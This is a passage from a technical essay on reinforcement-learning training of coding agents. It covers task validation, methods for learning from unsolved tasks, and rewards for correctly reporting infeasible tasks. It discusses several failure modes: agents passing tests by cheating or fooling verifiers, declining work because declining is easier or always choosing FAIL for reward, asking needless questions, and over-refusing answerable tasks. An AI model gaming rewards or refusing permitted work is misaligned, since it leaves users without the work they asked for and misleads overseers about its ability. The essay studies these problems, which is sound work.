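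These reasons do not support the execution check equally. If the environment is so broken that even the reference solution fails, the rollouts will usually all fail too, so the harm is mostly wasted computation, apart from the occasional rollout that passes by cheating. A verifier that accepts some correct solutions and rejects others does more harm, because it produces groups with mixed results, which do change the model. Running the reference solution does not catch this problem, because the reference solution passes. Misleading rewards are therefore mainly a reason to review the tests and the description, and the main reason to run the reference solution is to save computation. The check on the empty solution is an exception, since it directly prevents training from rewarding inaction.

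### The missing experiment

A direct test would be to train the same agent twice, once on validated tasks and once on the same pool of candidates without validation. The papers on these datasets do not seem to include this comparison. Badertdinov and colleagues list as a limitation that they did not train agents on differently filtered subsets of their data.

The closest evidence comes from Hua and colleagues, who used 1,000 tasks to train Qwen3-32B to imitate a stronger model's successful rollouts, removing one part of their pipeline at a time. With the full pipeline, the model scored 26.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks. It scored 22.8 per cent without the written criteria for checking and improving the tests, and 23.3 per cent without the criteria for the task descriptions. These differences amount to three or four benchmark tasks, so they are suggestive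 at best. Hua and colleagues kept the fail-to-pass check in every version, so the experiment concerns the quality of tests and descriptions only in tasks that had already passed it.

In another comparison, Hua and colleagues found that training on 6,000 successful rollouts gave a score of 33.4 per cent, while training on 10,000 that included failed and incomplete ones gave 28.2. This result does not support task validation, because they removed bad rollouts rather than bad tasks. A model trained by imitation copies the mistakes in its training rollouts, whereas reinforcement learning either pushes the model away from a failed rollout or ignores it. The CodeArts team's improvements over ordinary training on successful rollouts do not support task validation either, because they come from a stricter choice of rollouts and passages within them.

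Developers thus have a sound practical reason to validate tasks by execution. But no one has measured how much this improves the resulting agent, or whether it has drawbacks, such as making the agent less willing to report that something cannot be done.

### What a passing reference solution leaves open

The execution check guarantees that at least one solution passes the task's tests in its container. But the person who wrote that solution may have known things that the agent cannot find out. For example, Badertdinov and colleagues mention issues that refer to outside web pages, which the agent may be unable to open.

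Zhu and colleagues had a similar problem with the projects they generated from scratch. They had told their test-writing agent to be as strict as possible, and the tests allowed so little variation that a solver would have found it exceptionally difficult to pass them from the description alone. They therefore let the solver read the tests, but first encouraged it to write its own checks. Each task they kept had a solution, but a solver could not rely on the description to find it.

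One of the filters in *CLI-Universe* selects for this uncertainty. Each task has a hint, kept out of its description, that outlines the main steps of a solution. The pipeline keeps a task only if an agent succeeds with the hint and another attempt fails without it. Hua and colleagues intend this to remove easy tasks, and they check the descriptions for clarity beforehand. But an attempt without the hint can fail either because the task is hard or because the description lacks something the hint supplies, and the filter keeps the task in both cases.

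Badertdinov and colleagues ran seven strong models on 300 of their validated tasks, all of which have a solution that passes the tests. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, solved 25.2 per cent in a single attempt and 32.7 per cent within three. Some of the failures must reflect real difficulty, and others came from the unstated names and inaccessible pages, but here too the overall scores do not show how many failures had each cause.

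A reference solution also fixes what counts as the right answer. In every admitted task, the agent can earn the reward only by completing the work, and developers sometimes add incentives to keep working. Poolside gives a reward of −0.1 to an agent that stops before making a minimum number of tool calls, because some agents were giving up before they had verified a solution. An agent that keeps working until it runs out of time gets 0. Poolside compares each rollout with the others in its group, so if seven of eight rollouts run out of time and the eighth stops early, the early stop has an advantage of −0.1 and the rest have slightly positive ones. The update discourages stopping early and slightly encourages carrying on, even though no rollout solved the task.

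The KwaiKAT team also trains for persistence. It adds missing dependencies, failed commands and truncated output to its training environments so that the model learns to continue its diagnosis instead of stopping at the first sign of failure. That lesson is reasonable when the developer knows a solution exists. On an infeasible task, however, Poolside's rule would reward an agent that immediately found and reported the obstacle less than one that kept working uselessly until the time limit. A training set of only validated tasks would rarely expose this problem.

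## The case for keeping unsolved tasks and making them learnable

A model that fails all eight attempts at a task with a known solution may simply lack a skill the task requires. Critics of the pass-rate filter object that it drops such tasks, although a model has most to learn from tasks just beyond its ability. *Beacon* (2026), which concerns a model that uses tools to reason about images, argues that ordinary reinforcement learning wastes these examples even though they are particularly valuable for extending what the model can do.

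Keeping unsolved tasks in the pool is not enough to make them learnable. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes training on 190 mathematics problems that a small model had solved either in all of 512 attempts or in none. Every advantage was zero, so the updates came mainly from the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Developers who want to use unsolved tasks therefore have to change the advantages, the point where a rollout starts, the information the model gets, or the other tasks in the pool.

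### Changing the advantages

The smallest change is to the baseline. AERO, the method with which Zhang, Han and colleagues give unsolved problems extra attempts, also treats a problem's pass rate as uncertain. It starts from the assumption that every rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and after c passes in n rollouts it uses

estimated pass rate = (c + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

Eight failures give an estimate of 0.1 instead of 0. Each failed rollout then has an advantage of −0.1 before any scaling, and the update makes all eight less likely.

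When Zhang, Han and colleagues added this baseline to plain GRPO, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 31.8 to 32.2 per cent, and the share of problems it solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 58.0 to 59.4 per cent. The updates were about 1.5 times as large, but larger updates help only if they move the model in a useful direction. The baseline also applied to problems that the model always solved, so the small gain may not come from the unsolved ones.

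Penalizing all failures equally is likely to help little, because equal penalties carry no information about which failure came closest. If the model would solve a problem one time in a hundred, making the failures less probable shifts some probability to the success, but the rarer the success, the smaller the shift.

In *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore penalize some failed answers more than others. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the same 1,024 mathematics problems for ten updates and compared its failed answers to problems it soon solved with its failed answers to problems that stayed unsolved. The model had been less certain of its next word near the beginning of the answers in the first group. Their method, NAPO, gives larger penalties to failures with this early uncertainty, on the theory that the model can still change course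 there. They report that the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts rose by 10.0 points on the 2024 AIME (three problems) and 6.6 points on the 2025 AIME (two problems).

They call the problems that stayed unsolved dead ends, but these problems had only gone unsolved for a few updates. In one of their comparisons, with 64 attempts at each problem, 120 training problems went from unsolved to solved and 116 went from solved to unsolved. A model with a constant 1 per cent pass rate on a problem would fail all 64 attempts about half the time, so many of the 120 newly solved problems may have been solved by luck.

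Gan, Li and colleagues (2026) work with problems that the model has just begun to solve in *Learning from Hard Prompts*. If fewer than half of the model's 16 answers to a problem are correct, their method doubles the advantage of the correct ones. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 39.6 per cent over seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 34.6 under *DAPO*. An 8-billion-parameter model averaged 46.9 per cent, compared with 41.5. When the advantage was multiplied by 2.5 instead of 2, the smaller model averaged only 36.3.

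Their explanation is that dynamic sampling treats right and wrong answers to hard problems unevenly. At a pass rate of 0.1 and eight rollouts, dropping the all-fail groups nearly doubles the average penalty on a wrong answer but leaves the average bonus for a correct one almost unchanged. The algebra is right, but only the averages change. Dynamic sampling does not alter any advantage in the groups it keeps, so the results are better evidence for giving rare successes more weight than for this explanation of why that helps. The method also still discards groups without a success, so it does nothing for a problem until the model solves it once.

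### Starting from the middle of a rollout

A failed agent rollout may contain an hour of sound work before the mistake that ruins it. A developer can start new attempts partway through the rollout so that the agent doesn't have to repeat that work.

In *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do this with a method called Prefix Sampling. If one or two of eight rollouts pass, the system saves the opening of a successful one. It later repeats the saved actions in a fresh container to rebuild the files and the conversation, and the model continues from there. Training updates the model only on what it writes after that point. If six or seven rollouts pass, the system instead starts the model from the opening of a failed one. It adjusts the length of the opening during training, aiming for a pass rate of one half. In a run on mathematics problems, groups of rollouts that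 had started with one pass in eight averaged a pass rate of 48.5 per cent when restarted from a successful opening.

On SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of 500 SWE-bench tasks, the method raised the best score of Qwen3-14B from 27.4 to 29.5 per cent. It reached the baseline's best score in 66 hours instead of 133. With Qwen3-32B, it came within the margin of error of the baseline's best score in 173 hours instead of 268.

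These results support keeping unsolved tasks less strongly than they may seem to. Prefix Sampling needs a successful rollout to copy from, so it discards every group without one. In an experiment with a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics, much of the benefit also came from making easy problems harder. The baseline took 211 updates to converge. Giving the model a head start on hard problems reduced this to 186, and adding the handicap on easy problems reduced it to 110.

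When every attempt at a task fails, the model needs another source of help. Hou and colleagues use a stronger model. *SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the model being trained and the verifier's feedback. It runs each rollout in its own small virtual machine and saves the machine's files and the agent's context after every turn. It begins with two rollouts of a task. If both fail, the model reads them together with feedback such as the names of the failing tests, chooses points from which to resume, and writes the first turn of each continuation. Three continuations from each original rollout bring the group to eight. The feedback is left out of the text on which the model then trains, so that it can learn to make the better choice unaided.

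With Qwen3.8-27B, the results on three agent benchmarks were:

| Benchmark | Before training (per cent) | GRPO | SPROUT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro v2 Hard | 62.7 | 74.5 | 84.3 |
| DeepSWE | 37.2 | 33.6 | 40.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 49.4 | 39.3 | 64.0 |

SPROUT also took 39.5 per cent less time per update. But GRPO, the baseline, made the model worse on two of the three benchmarks, which accounts for part of SPROUT's lead.

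*FC-SWE* (2026) describes a simpler version, which restores the repository to its original state and lets the agent try again after seeing its failed patch and the verifier's feedback. This beat GRPO on SWE-bench Verified by 2.9 points with one attempt per task and 4.3 with two. *Can David Beat Goliath?* (2026) applies the idea to agents that search for documents. Their reward measures how much of the needed evidence they have found, so the system can pick the best failed rollout and restart it just after the last search that found new evidence.

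### Hints from a known solution

A developer who has a reference solution can show the model part of it during training. In *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026), the model first attempts every problem without help. If every attempt at a problem fails, the model sees the first part of the solution on the next pass through the data. Because the opening of a solution does not always help, the model learns from a hinted answer only if it earns a higher reward than every unhinted answer to the same problem.

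*POPE* (2026) uses as a hint the shortest opening of a solution that lets the starting model succeed once, and mixes hinted and unhinted problems in equal numbers. The model gradually learns to solve hard problems without the hint, including ones on which standard reinforcement learning makes no progress. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a second model to write the hints. This second model receives the problem, one failed answer and the reference solution, so its hints can address the mistake the first model made.

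In *Beacon*, the hints come from a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which first has to solve the problem. The system keeps only Gemini's correct solutions and turns them into hints that do not contain the answer. It then updates the model being trained as if the hint had not been given, so that the model does not come to depend on it.

A stronger model can also supply whole solutions. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) starts from a method in which a teacher model scores the student's answers. On problems the student never solves, these scores mostly discourage the answer it gave without indicating a better one. The paper therefore has the student imitate correct solutions that the teacher prepared in advance. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) compares two methods that add teacher solutions to training. For both sizes of student, scores rose on image tasks but fell on text and video.

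### Imitating the sound steps of failed rollouts

Failed rollouts can also be useful outside reinforcement learning. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) studied distillation, in which a smaller model imitates a stronger model's rollouts. Developers normally keep only the successful rollouts, which would mean discarding 61 per cent of the collection used in the study. But when the researchers read 20 failed rollouts by hand, they judged at most 24 per cent of the steps to be mistakes.

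Their method has another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, label each step of a failed rollout. The student still sees the harmful steps but does not learn to reproduce them. If the stronger model later recovered from a mistake, the student can learn the recovery. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on different mixtures and tested it on SWE-bench Verified:

| Rollouts imitated | Tasks solved (per cent) |
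|---|---|
| None | 7.0 |
| 5,000 failed | 28.5 |
| 5,000 failed, without the harmful steps | 29.7 |
| 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed | 28.5 |
| 5,000 successful | 30.9 |
| 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed, the latter without the harmful steps | 32.2 |

Failed rollouts alone account for most of the improvement. JetBrains Research's *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, a blog post on the same work, attributes this to the student learning how the stronger model reasons and uses tools, which it can do even when the final patch fails. Removing the harmful steps adds a little more. The gain over successful rollouts alone is 1.3 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.4 to 2.3.

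The labels were rough, and the critic found only 28 per cent of the harmful steps among 444 that people had also labelled. Removing the steps it labelled harmful from the successful rollouts as well lowered the score to 29.4. The experiment is good evidence that failed attempts contain useful work. It is weaker evidence about tasks that nobody has solved, because a task with a failed rollout may also have had a successful one.

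### Adding easier versions of the task

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) kept an unsolved task in the training data unchanged and made it learnable by adding smaller versions of the same problem. The task was a search problem on a graph, a network of connected points, at a size that the starting model never solved. Plain reinforcement learning failed, as did rewards for partial progress, a finer division of credit among the steps, and a bonus for varied answers. Adding only very easy versions was not enough, but adding every available easier version worked, so the developer did not have to find the ideal difficulty.

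They tested only this one type of task, and software issues rarely come in graded sizes. The result shows that a task with a pass rate of zero can become solvable later, which is a reason not to delete it permanently. But the model learned from problems it could sometimes solve, as defenders of filtering would expect.

### When no solution exists

All these remedies rest on the assumption that a successful rollout is possible. On an infeasible task, they would behave as follows:

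| Remedy | Effect on an infeasible task |
|---|---|
| Penalties for all-fail groups | Penalize every rollout, including one with a correct infeasibility report |
| Doubled advantages for rare successes | Do nothing while every rollout fails, but double the advantage of one that fools the verifier |
| Prefix Sampling | Finds no successful rollout to copy and discards the task |
| Restarts guided by the verifier | Spend more computation and steer the agent towards whatever the tests demand |
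| Hints | Have no valid solution to draw on; if the answer key is wrong, they lead the model to the wrong answer |
| Imitating sound steps | Requires the critic to imagine a solution and judge each step against it |
| Easier versions | Improve related skills but leave the task at zero |

When no rollout can ever pass, AERO's penalties also favour longer failures on balance. The formula in Zhang, Han and colleagues' paper divides each rollout's contribution by its length, so the push against each word is stronger in a short rollout than in a long one. Without that division, equal penalties should cancel out on average, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline leaves the average update unchanged. With it, an agent that found the obstacle and reported it after ten steps would fare worse than one that kept going until it ran out of time. The paper's experiments use single answers to mathematics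 and programming problems, so they do not show how large this effect would be in agents.

Verifier feedback creates a different problem when tasks are underspecified. In the scikit-learn task, for example, a system like SPROUT could learn about the unmentioned deprecation warning from the failing test and steer a continuation towards it. The model would then train on the successful continuation without that feedback, and so learn to guess an unstated requirement when perhaps it should have asked about it.

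Step Rejection Fine-Tuning most openly assumes that tasks are solvable. Under its instructions, the critic must construct an "ideal solution path" and call a step good only if that path requires it. Explaining why a task is impossible is not part of any such path, so if an agent stopped to do this, the critic would probably label the explanation harmful or unnecessary.

The papers on AERO, Prefix Sampling, doubled advantages and Step Rejection Fine-Tuning report no test on tasks known to be infeasible. Some of the hint methods have a partial safeguard. *Beacon* requires a correct solution from the stronger model, and *POPE* requires an opening from which the starting model succeeds. Either condition would keep most infeasible tasks from producing hints. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* ignores hints that do not raise the reward, but this does not protect against a wrong answer key,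 because a hint that leads to the key's wrong answer raises the reward. Where these checks work, they keep the model from learning something false, but they do not reward it for reporting that a task cannot be done.

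## The case for training on infeasible tasks and rewarding a correct report

Some researchers want developers to keep infeasible tasks in the training data, or make them on purpose, and to count it as a success when an agent correctly reports that a task is infeasible.

In the version of the `kernS` task where the agent cannot write to SymPy's files, every rollout scores 0 on the hidden tests. If the developer instead gives 1 point for a correct report, and one of eight rollouts submits one, that rollout has an advantage of about +2.65 and the other seven have about −0.38 each. The update therefore makes the agent more likely to report the obstacle.

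The published experiments that compare such rewards mostly use puzzles, mathematics and other questions that a model answers in a single response, without tools. These experiments are good evidence about how the rewards work, but only indirect evidence about agents.

### How much to reward a report

The simplest design rewards a correct report as highly as a correct solution. *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (2025) does this for puzzles and mathematics with its UnsolvableRL method. The model earns 1 point for either and 0 for a wrong solution, and it loses half a point if it calls a solvable problem unsolvable. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) uses almost the same scale for questions that lack necessary information, but takes off a full point for declining a well-defined question. Its method, Judge-Then-Solve, is meant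 for models that detect the missing information but keep reasoning. The model learns to mark a question as answerable before solving it. Among responses that fail to decline an unanswerable question, shorter ones score higher.

In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) split the one-point reward for a correct report into two parts. On an unanswerable question, the model gets 0.3 for admitting that it does not know and 0.7 for identifying what is missing. One question asks for x² + y without defining y, so a full report has to say that y is missing. A second language model compares the explanation with a reference.

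*Knowing When to Quit* (Guan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called CaRL. For every problem, it gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer.

Applied to `kernS`, and leaving aside points for format and length, the four scales would give these rewards:

| What the agent does | UnsolvableRL | Judge-Then-Solve | Abstain-R1 | CaRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
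| Ordinary task: repairs the bug | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary task: hands in a wrong repair | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Ordinary task: declares it impossible | −0.5 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Read-only task: claims a repair | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Read-only task: declares it impossible, without the right reason | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Read-only task: names the missing write access | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

CaRL is the only one of the four that works without knowing which tasks are infeasible. That makes it easy to apply, but it cannot separate infeasible tasks from tasks that are too hard. An attempt that succeeds with probability p earns an average reward of 2p − 1, so declining is better when p is below one half. A task that an agent solves three times in eight is a good one to learn from, but the agent would average −0.25 by trying it and 0 by declining.

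UnsolvableRL gives the model a separate reply for problems beyond its ability. The reward for that reply is positive only while the model's accuracy on the problem is below a target. The target starts low, to encourage attempts, and rises during training.

Under GRPO, the exact reward amounts in the table often matter less than they appear to. If a group contains only two different rewards, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap between them. A group with one report rewarded 1 and seven attempts rewarded 0 therefore produces the same advantages as a group with one refusal rewarded 0 and seven attempts rewarded −1.

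The reward amounts do matter when a group contains three different rewards. Suppose that, on the read-only task, one rollout names the missing write access, three give a bare refusal, saying only that the task is impossible, and four claim a repair. Under Abstain-R1's scale, their respective advantages are about +2.38, +0.20 and −0.74. Later in training, four rollouts might name the obstacle, three give a bare refusal and one claim a repair. The advantages are then +0.97, −0.78 and −1.54. The update therefore slightly encourages a bare refusal at first, then discourages it once better reports are common.

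Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, remove a necessary fact from questions and score the responses at five levels. Asking for the fact earns 1, giving a formula that contains the unknown earns 0.6, and declining earns 0.3. Answering on a stated assumption loses 0.3, and silently inventing the fact loses 1. For the read-only task, asking for write access would rank first, then supplying a patch for the user to apply, then reporting that the change is impossible. This order makes sense when the user can supply what is missing. But if an agent has to recover eleven records and only five ever existed, the user cannot supply the other six, so a plain report is the best response.

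### What models learned from these rewards

UnsolvableQA, the dataset for UnsolvableRL, has 637 training problems and 699 test problems, nearly half of them unsolvable. Most of the unsolvable ones are puzzles that a program can prove have no solution. To make an unsolvable maze, for instance, the program puts an obstacle at a junction on every valid route, then searches the maze to confirm that no route is left. For mathematics, a language model adds a contradiction to a competition problem and then checks the result.

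Training two Qwen3 models with and without the unsolvable problems gave these results, averaged over six kinds of problem:

| Model and training | Solvable problems solved (per cent) | Unsolvable problems recognized (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, before training | 48.4 | 36.3 |
| Solvable problems only | 65.9 | 41.7 |
| Both kinds, same number of updates | 62.5 | 85.4 |
| Both kinds, longer training | 69.5 | 90.9 |
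| 1.7 billion parameters, before training | 24.5 | 37.6 |
| Solvable problems only | 27.9 | 1.5 |
| Both kinds, same number of updates | 26.9 | 75.9 |
| Both kinds, longer training | 28.3 | 79.4 |

At an equal number of updates, adding unsolvable problems to training raised recognition of such problems by 44 points in the larger model and 74 in the smaller one. Accuracy on solvable problems fell by about 3 points and 1 point, respectively. *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* also claims that accuracy on solvable problems improves, but that claim is based on longer runs, which were not compared with a solvable-only run of the same length.

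The larger model's results are more convincing. It solved 96 per cent of the solvable mazes and recognized 99 per cent of the unsolvable ones. The smaller model recognized 97 per cent of the unsolvable mazes but solved only 9 per cent of the solvable ones, and it could get similar figures by calling almost every maze unsolvable. The larger model did worse in mathematics, where the paper's averages imply that it recognized about 62 per cent of the contradictory competition problems, although one table gives 85.0 per cent.

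It is easier to teach a model to recognize that a question has no answer than to explain why. Liang and colleagues first had a 3-billion-parameter model imitate 4,600 worked examples, then trained it with GRPO on a mixture in which about 30 per cent of the questions were unanswerable. On their test, the share of unanswerable questions that the model declined rose from 9.4 to 68.1 per cent, and the share in which it also identified the missing information rose from 0.6 to 55.1 per cent. Without the imitation stage, the model still declined 65.1 per cent but identified the missing information in only 8.5 per cent. Removing the extra reward for explanations instead lowered that share only to 50.2 per cent. A developer who wants useful reports probably needs to train the model on examples of them as well as reward them.

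Examples may also be necessary because a reward for declining has no effect if no rollout ever declines. Guan and colleagues tested models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. They report that, unless the prompt encouraged admitting defeat, models declined 0 per cent of the puzzles at every level of difficulty, except for one model that declined under 1 per cent. However, their main results list two untrained models that declined 8 and 14 per cent, so it is less clear how often models decline before training.

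Their solution turns failures into refusals. The system takes a rollout with a wrong answer, keeps the reasoning, and replaces the answer with an apology and a statement that the model cannot solve the problem. The model then summarizes how far it got. The system adds the rewritten rollout to the group with a reward of 0. Eight wrong answers alone would all have zero advantage, but with eight rewritten copies in the group, each wrong answer has an advantage of −1 and each refusal has +1.

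Before training, 65.5 per cent of Qwen3-8B's unsuccessful responses on Countdown were wrong answers and the rest were refusals. Training with CaRL reduced the proportion of wrong answers among unsuccessful responses to 7.0 per cent, while accuracy rose slightly, from 59.7 to 61.0 per cent. Training with the same rewards but no rewritten rollouts raised it to 99 per cent. The rewriting mattered less for the 14-billion-parameter model, where the rewards alone reduced the proportion from 78.6 to 23 per cent and the full method reduced it to 1 per cent.

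Some of this carried over to Sudoku, which was not part of the training. Wrong answers fell from 89.4 to 43.0 per cent of the 8-billion-parameter model's unsuccessful responses. Its accuracy hardly changed, but the larger model's fell by 5.9 points. Since these puzzles have solutions, the experiment shows that a model can learn to stop when a problem is too hard for it, but not that it can recognize an impossible one.

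Most of these tests ask a question and leave the model free to decline, whereas users usually tell an agent to do the work. Yin (2026), in *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists*, tested this situation with what he calls a knock-in study, which adds one kind of training to a model and compares it with the same model without it. The prompts told a 14-billion-parameter model to act on an analysis whose evidence did not support its conclusion, and did not invite it to check. Training raised correct refusals from 25 to 100 per cent of 40 cases, and the trained model wrongly rejected 1.1 per cent of 281 sound claims.

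Yin also trained a version on the same material with the claims and answers scrambled. It refused correctly in only 5 per cent of the cases and rejected 91.1 per cent of the sound claims. Badly wrong labels can therefore make a model refuse indiscriminately, so a developer has to know which tasks are infeasible before rewarding reports about them.

The study has several weaknesses. Other models rated the responses. Imitation alone reached 100 per cent, so the experiment cannot show that reinforcement learning added anything. The trained model almost never checked a number or calculation itself. This matters for agents because they often have to discover an obstacle by trying something, such as writing to a file.

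Prompting can achieve part of the effect without training. Liang and colleagues' untrained model declined 9.4 per cent of unanswerable questions without examples in the prompt and 59.2 per cent with five. But Guan and colleagues found that more than 80 per cent of futile attempts on their hardest puzzles persisted despite explicit instructions.

### Over-refusal

Critics object that a model rewarded for declining will decline too often. *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* uses a short calculation to set its penalty. Let u be the probability that a problem is unsolvable, as far as the model can tell. Let s be its chance of solving a solvable problem, and let f be the penalty for wrongly calling one unsolvable. An attempt earns (1 − u)s on average, and a declaration of unsolvability earns u − (1 − u)f. Trying is therefore better when

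u < (s + f) ÷ (1 + s + f)

Suppose a model earns 1 for solving a task or for correctly reporting that it is infeasible, and has a 10% chance of solving the task if it is feasible (s = 0.1). If there is no penalty for reporting a feasible task as infeasible, the model should try only when the probability that the task is infeasible (u) is below 0.09. A penalty of 0.5 raises that limit to 0.375.

That is still not enough to rule out blanket refusal. About 45 per cent of UnsolvableQA's training problems are unsolvable, so a model that succeeds 10 per cent of the time and cannot tell the two kinds apart would do best by declaring every problem unsolvable. A penalty of 1 would raise the limit to 52 per cent, making it better to try. A smaller share of unsolvable problems would also help.

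Liang and colleagues tested the penalty directly:

| Training | Answerable questions answered correctly (per cent) | Answerable questions declined | Unanswerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8 | 18.8 | 9.4 |
| No unanswerable questions | 67.5 | 0.5 | 4.4 |
| No penalty for wrongly declining | 46.1 | 36.2 | 82.4 |
| Penalty of 0.5 | 57.1 | 22.8 | 63.9 |
| Penalty of 1 | 57.2 | 20.4 | 68.1 |

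They stress that the final model answers more questions correctly than the model they started from. But a developer choosing training data would compare it with the version trained without unanswerable questions, which scored 10 points higher on answerable questions and declined almost none of them, while the final model declines one in five. That would be a serious drawback in a software agent, although results from a 3-billion-parameter model may not hold for larger ones.

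Tong and colleagues found a smaller loss of accuracy. Qwen3-8B scored 93.9 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, after training on solvable questions alone. It scored 91.5 per cent with their method, in which about 30 per cent of the training questions are missing facts, and 88.0 per cent when training rewarded plain refusals instead of the method's five kinds of response. On LiveBench, a broader test, their method and solvable-only training both scored 59.0.

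The proportion of incomplete questions had a large effect in shorter training runs. The behaviour score in this table comes from Tong and colleagues' own benchmark, on which a judge model sorts responses into the same five categories as the reward:

| Share of questions with a missing fact | Behaviour score | GSM8K (per cent) | AIME 2024 (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 28.3 | 92.5 | 63.3 |
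| 30 per cent | 43.8 | 90.1 | 60.8 |
| 50 per cent | 53.2 | 82.1 | 52.6 |

Raising the share of unsolvable problems in training from 30 to 50 per cent lowered scores by about 8 points on both mathematics tests. Tong and colleagues chose 30 per cent as a compromise. The right share for agents could be quite different, since their users may rarely ask for impossible tasks.

### Declining as a way to avoid work

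An agent may also decline a task because declining is easier than doing it. Agents that operate a desktop computer can already do this with one command. In *OS-MAP* (2025), a test environment for such agents, an agent ends a task with the command DONE or FAIL and receives a reward of 1 or 0. Two widely used benchmarks, OSWorld and WindowsAgentArena, include infeasible tasks, such as requests that depend on a feature the system no longer has. *Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use* (2025) points out that an agent can get a perfect score on these tasks by always choosing FAIL. In its tests, a weaker model did much better on the infeasible tasks than a stronger one. The paper's revised version of WindowsAgentArena therefore leaves them out.

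A developer can make this strategy unprofitable in training by pairing each infeasible task with a similar-looking feasible one and penalizing the agent for declining the feasible one. Extra credit for giving the right reason also helps if the check on the reason is reliable. Yin's automatic judge accepted 56.2 per cent of the responses from the model trained on scrambled data, but 5.0 per cent passed when rated without knowledge of the training. A model trained against such a judge could learn to give plausible excuses. Agent developers can check the reason more reliably if they create the obstacle themselves. For example, someone who removes write access from the `kernS` task knows what a correct report must mention and can check whether the agent tried to write before it gave up.

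An agent can also ask questions as an excuse for not doing the work. OpenAI includes requests for unnecessary confirmation among the deceptive behaviours it tests for in its system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking. A reward scale that ranks asking highest, as Tong and colleagues' does, would need a penalty for needless questions before a developer used it to train agents.

### When an option to decline stops the learning

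Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, describe a more serious failure, in which a model ends up declining almost everything, including questions it can answer. They study a rule that gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −λ for a wrong answer. A model that maximized its expected reward would answer whenever its chance of being right exceeded λ/(1 + λ), which is one half for λ = 1 and 0.82 for λ = 4.5.

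All questions share the model's parameters, so training does not adjust the choice to answer or decline separately for each one. If answering loses points on average across the training data, the updates can make the model less likely to answer any question, even an easy one. The model then has trouble recovering. If a is the probability that it answers, the gradient from the rewards and the gradient from the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model both contain the factor a(1 − a). This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand, so both gradients shrink as the model stops answering. Meanwhile, the average reward climbs towards zero because declining scores zero, so the training curve looks like steady improvement.

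Che and colleagues reproduced this with Qwen2.5-1.5B on short factual questions, using a mixture in which answering lost points on average. They tracked 500 separate questions that the model answered correctly 94 to 97 per cent of the time when it had to answer. In all three runs, the median probability of answering these questions fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten updates. The median stayed at 1.000 when they removed the reward signal from only the hard training questions, which is strong evidence that those questions caused the collapse. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten updates and recovered only after more than 6,000.

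Dynamic sampling does not prevent the collapse, because it needs extra rollouts to replace the groups it discards, which leaves the rewards' average effect per rollout unchanged. GRPO also distorts the penalty for a wrong answer, λ. When one rollout in a group of eight answers and seven decline, the answer's advantage is +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the value of λ. Once answers are rare, a penalty of 4.5 therefore has the same effect as a penalty of 1.

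They fix this by removing the option to decline during training. The model answers every question and also reports a confidence c between 0 and 1. It receives a reward of 1 − (Y − c)², where Y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, plus a larger reward for being right. The first part is highest on average when c equals the true chance of being right. Alone, it could reward a model for giving a hopeless answer to a hard question and reporting low confidence, so the second part has to outweigh it. After training, the developer sets a confidence threshold, and the system declines whenever c falls below it.

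With this method, the share of questions on which the 1.5-billion-parameter model was confident enough to answer rose from 47 to about 80 per cent, and accuracy rose from 43 to 69 per cent. Che and colleagues used a small added component to read the confidence from the model's internal state, so they have not shown that a model can learn to state it reliably in words. In the collapse experiments, the model chose between answering and declining with its first word, and the experiments did not test refusals in free text.

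Some rewards for infeasibility reports are more exposed to this problem than others. CaRL uses the rule with λ = 1, so the problem arises when the average success rate is below one half. Qwen3-8B solved about 60 per cent of the Countdown puzzles, which may be why its training did not collapse. Software tasks are often harder. The best model that Badertdinov and colleagues tried on their validated tasks solved only about 25 per cent in one attempt, so attempting those tasks would be a losing choice on average under CaRL's rewards.

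Labelled infeasible tasks give more protection against a collapse into always declining. If 30 per cent of the tasks are infeasible, a model that always declines without a useful reason averages −0.61 on Abstain-R1's reward scale. A model that always attempts the task averages at least 0, so the reward gives no initial push towards always declining.

Reporting confidence suits questions better than agent tasks. On the read-only `kernS` task, the agent would have to attempt the repair and report low confidence in it, but the user would not learn from a low number that write access is missing. A failed attempt may also delete or change something on a user's computer, though it is harmless in a training container. An agent often needs to decide to stop before it has produced a result to rate.

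### How much of this applies to agents

UnsolvableRL, Abstain-R1, CaRL and the methods of Tong, Yin and Che and their colleagues all train a model on single responses without tools, where the obstacle is either in the question's text or in the model's own limits. An agent may encounter an obstacle only after dozens of steps, and may have changed files by then. A reward for the final report does not indicate which of those steps the agent should have skipped.

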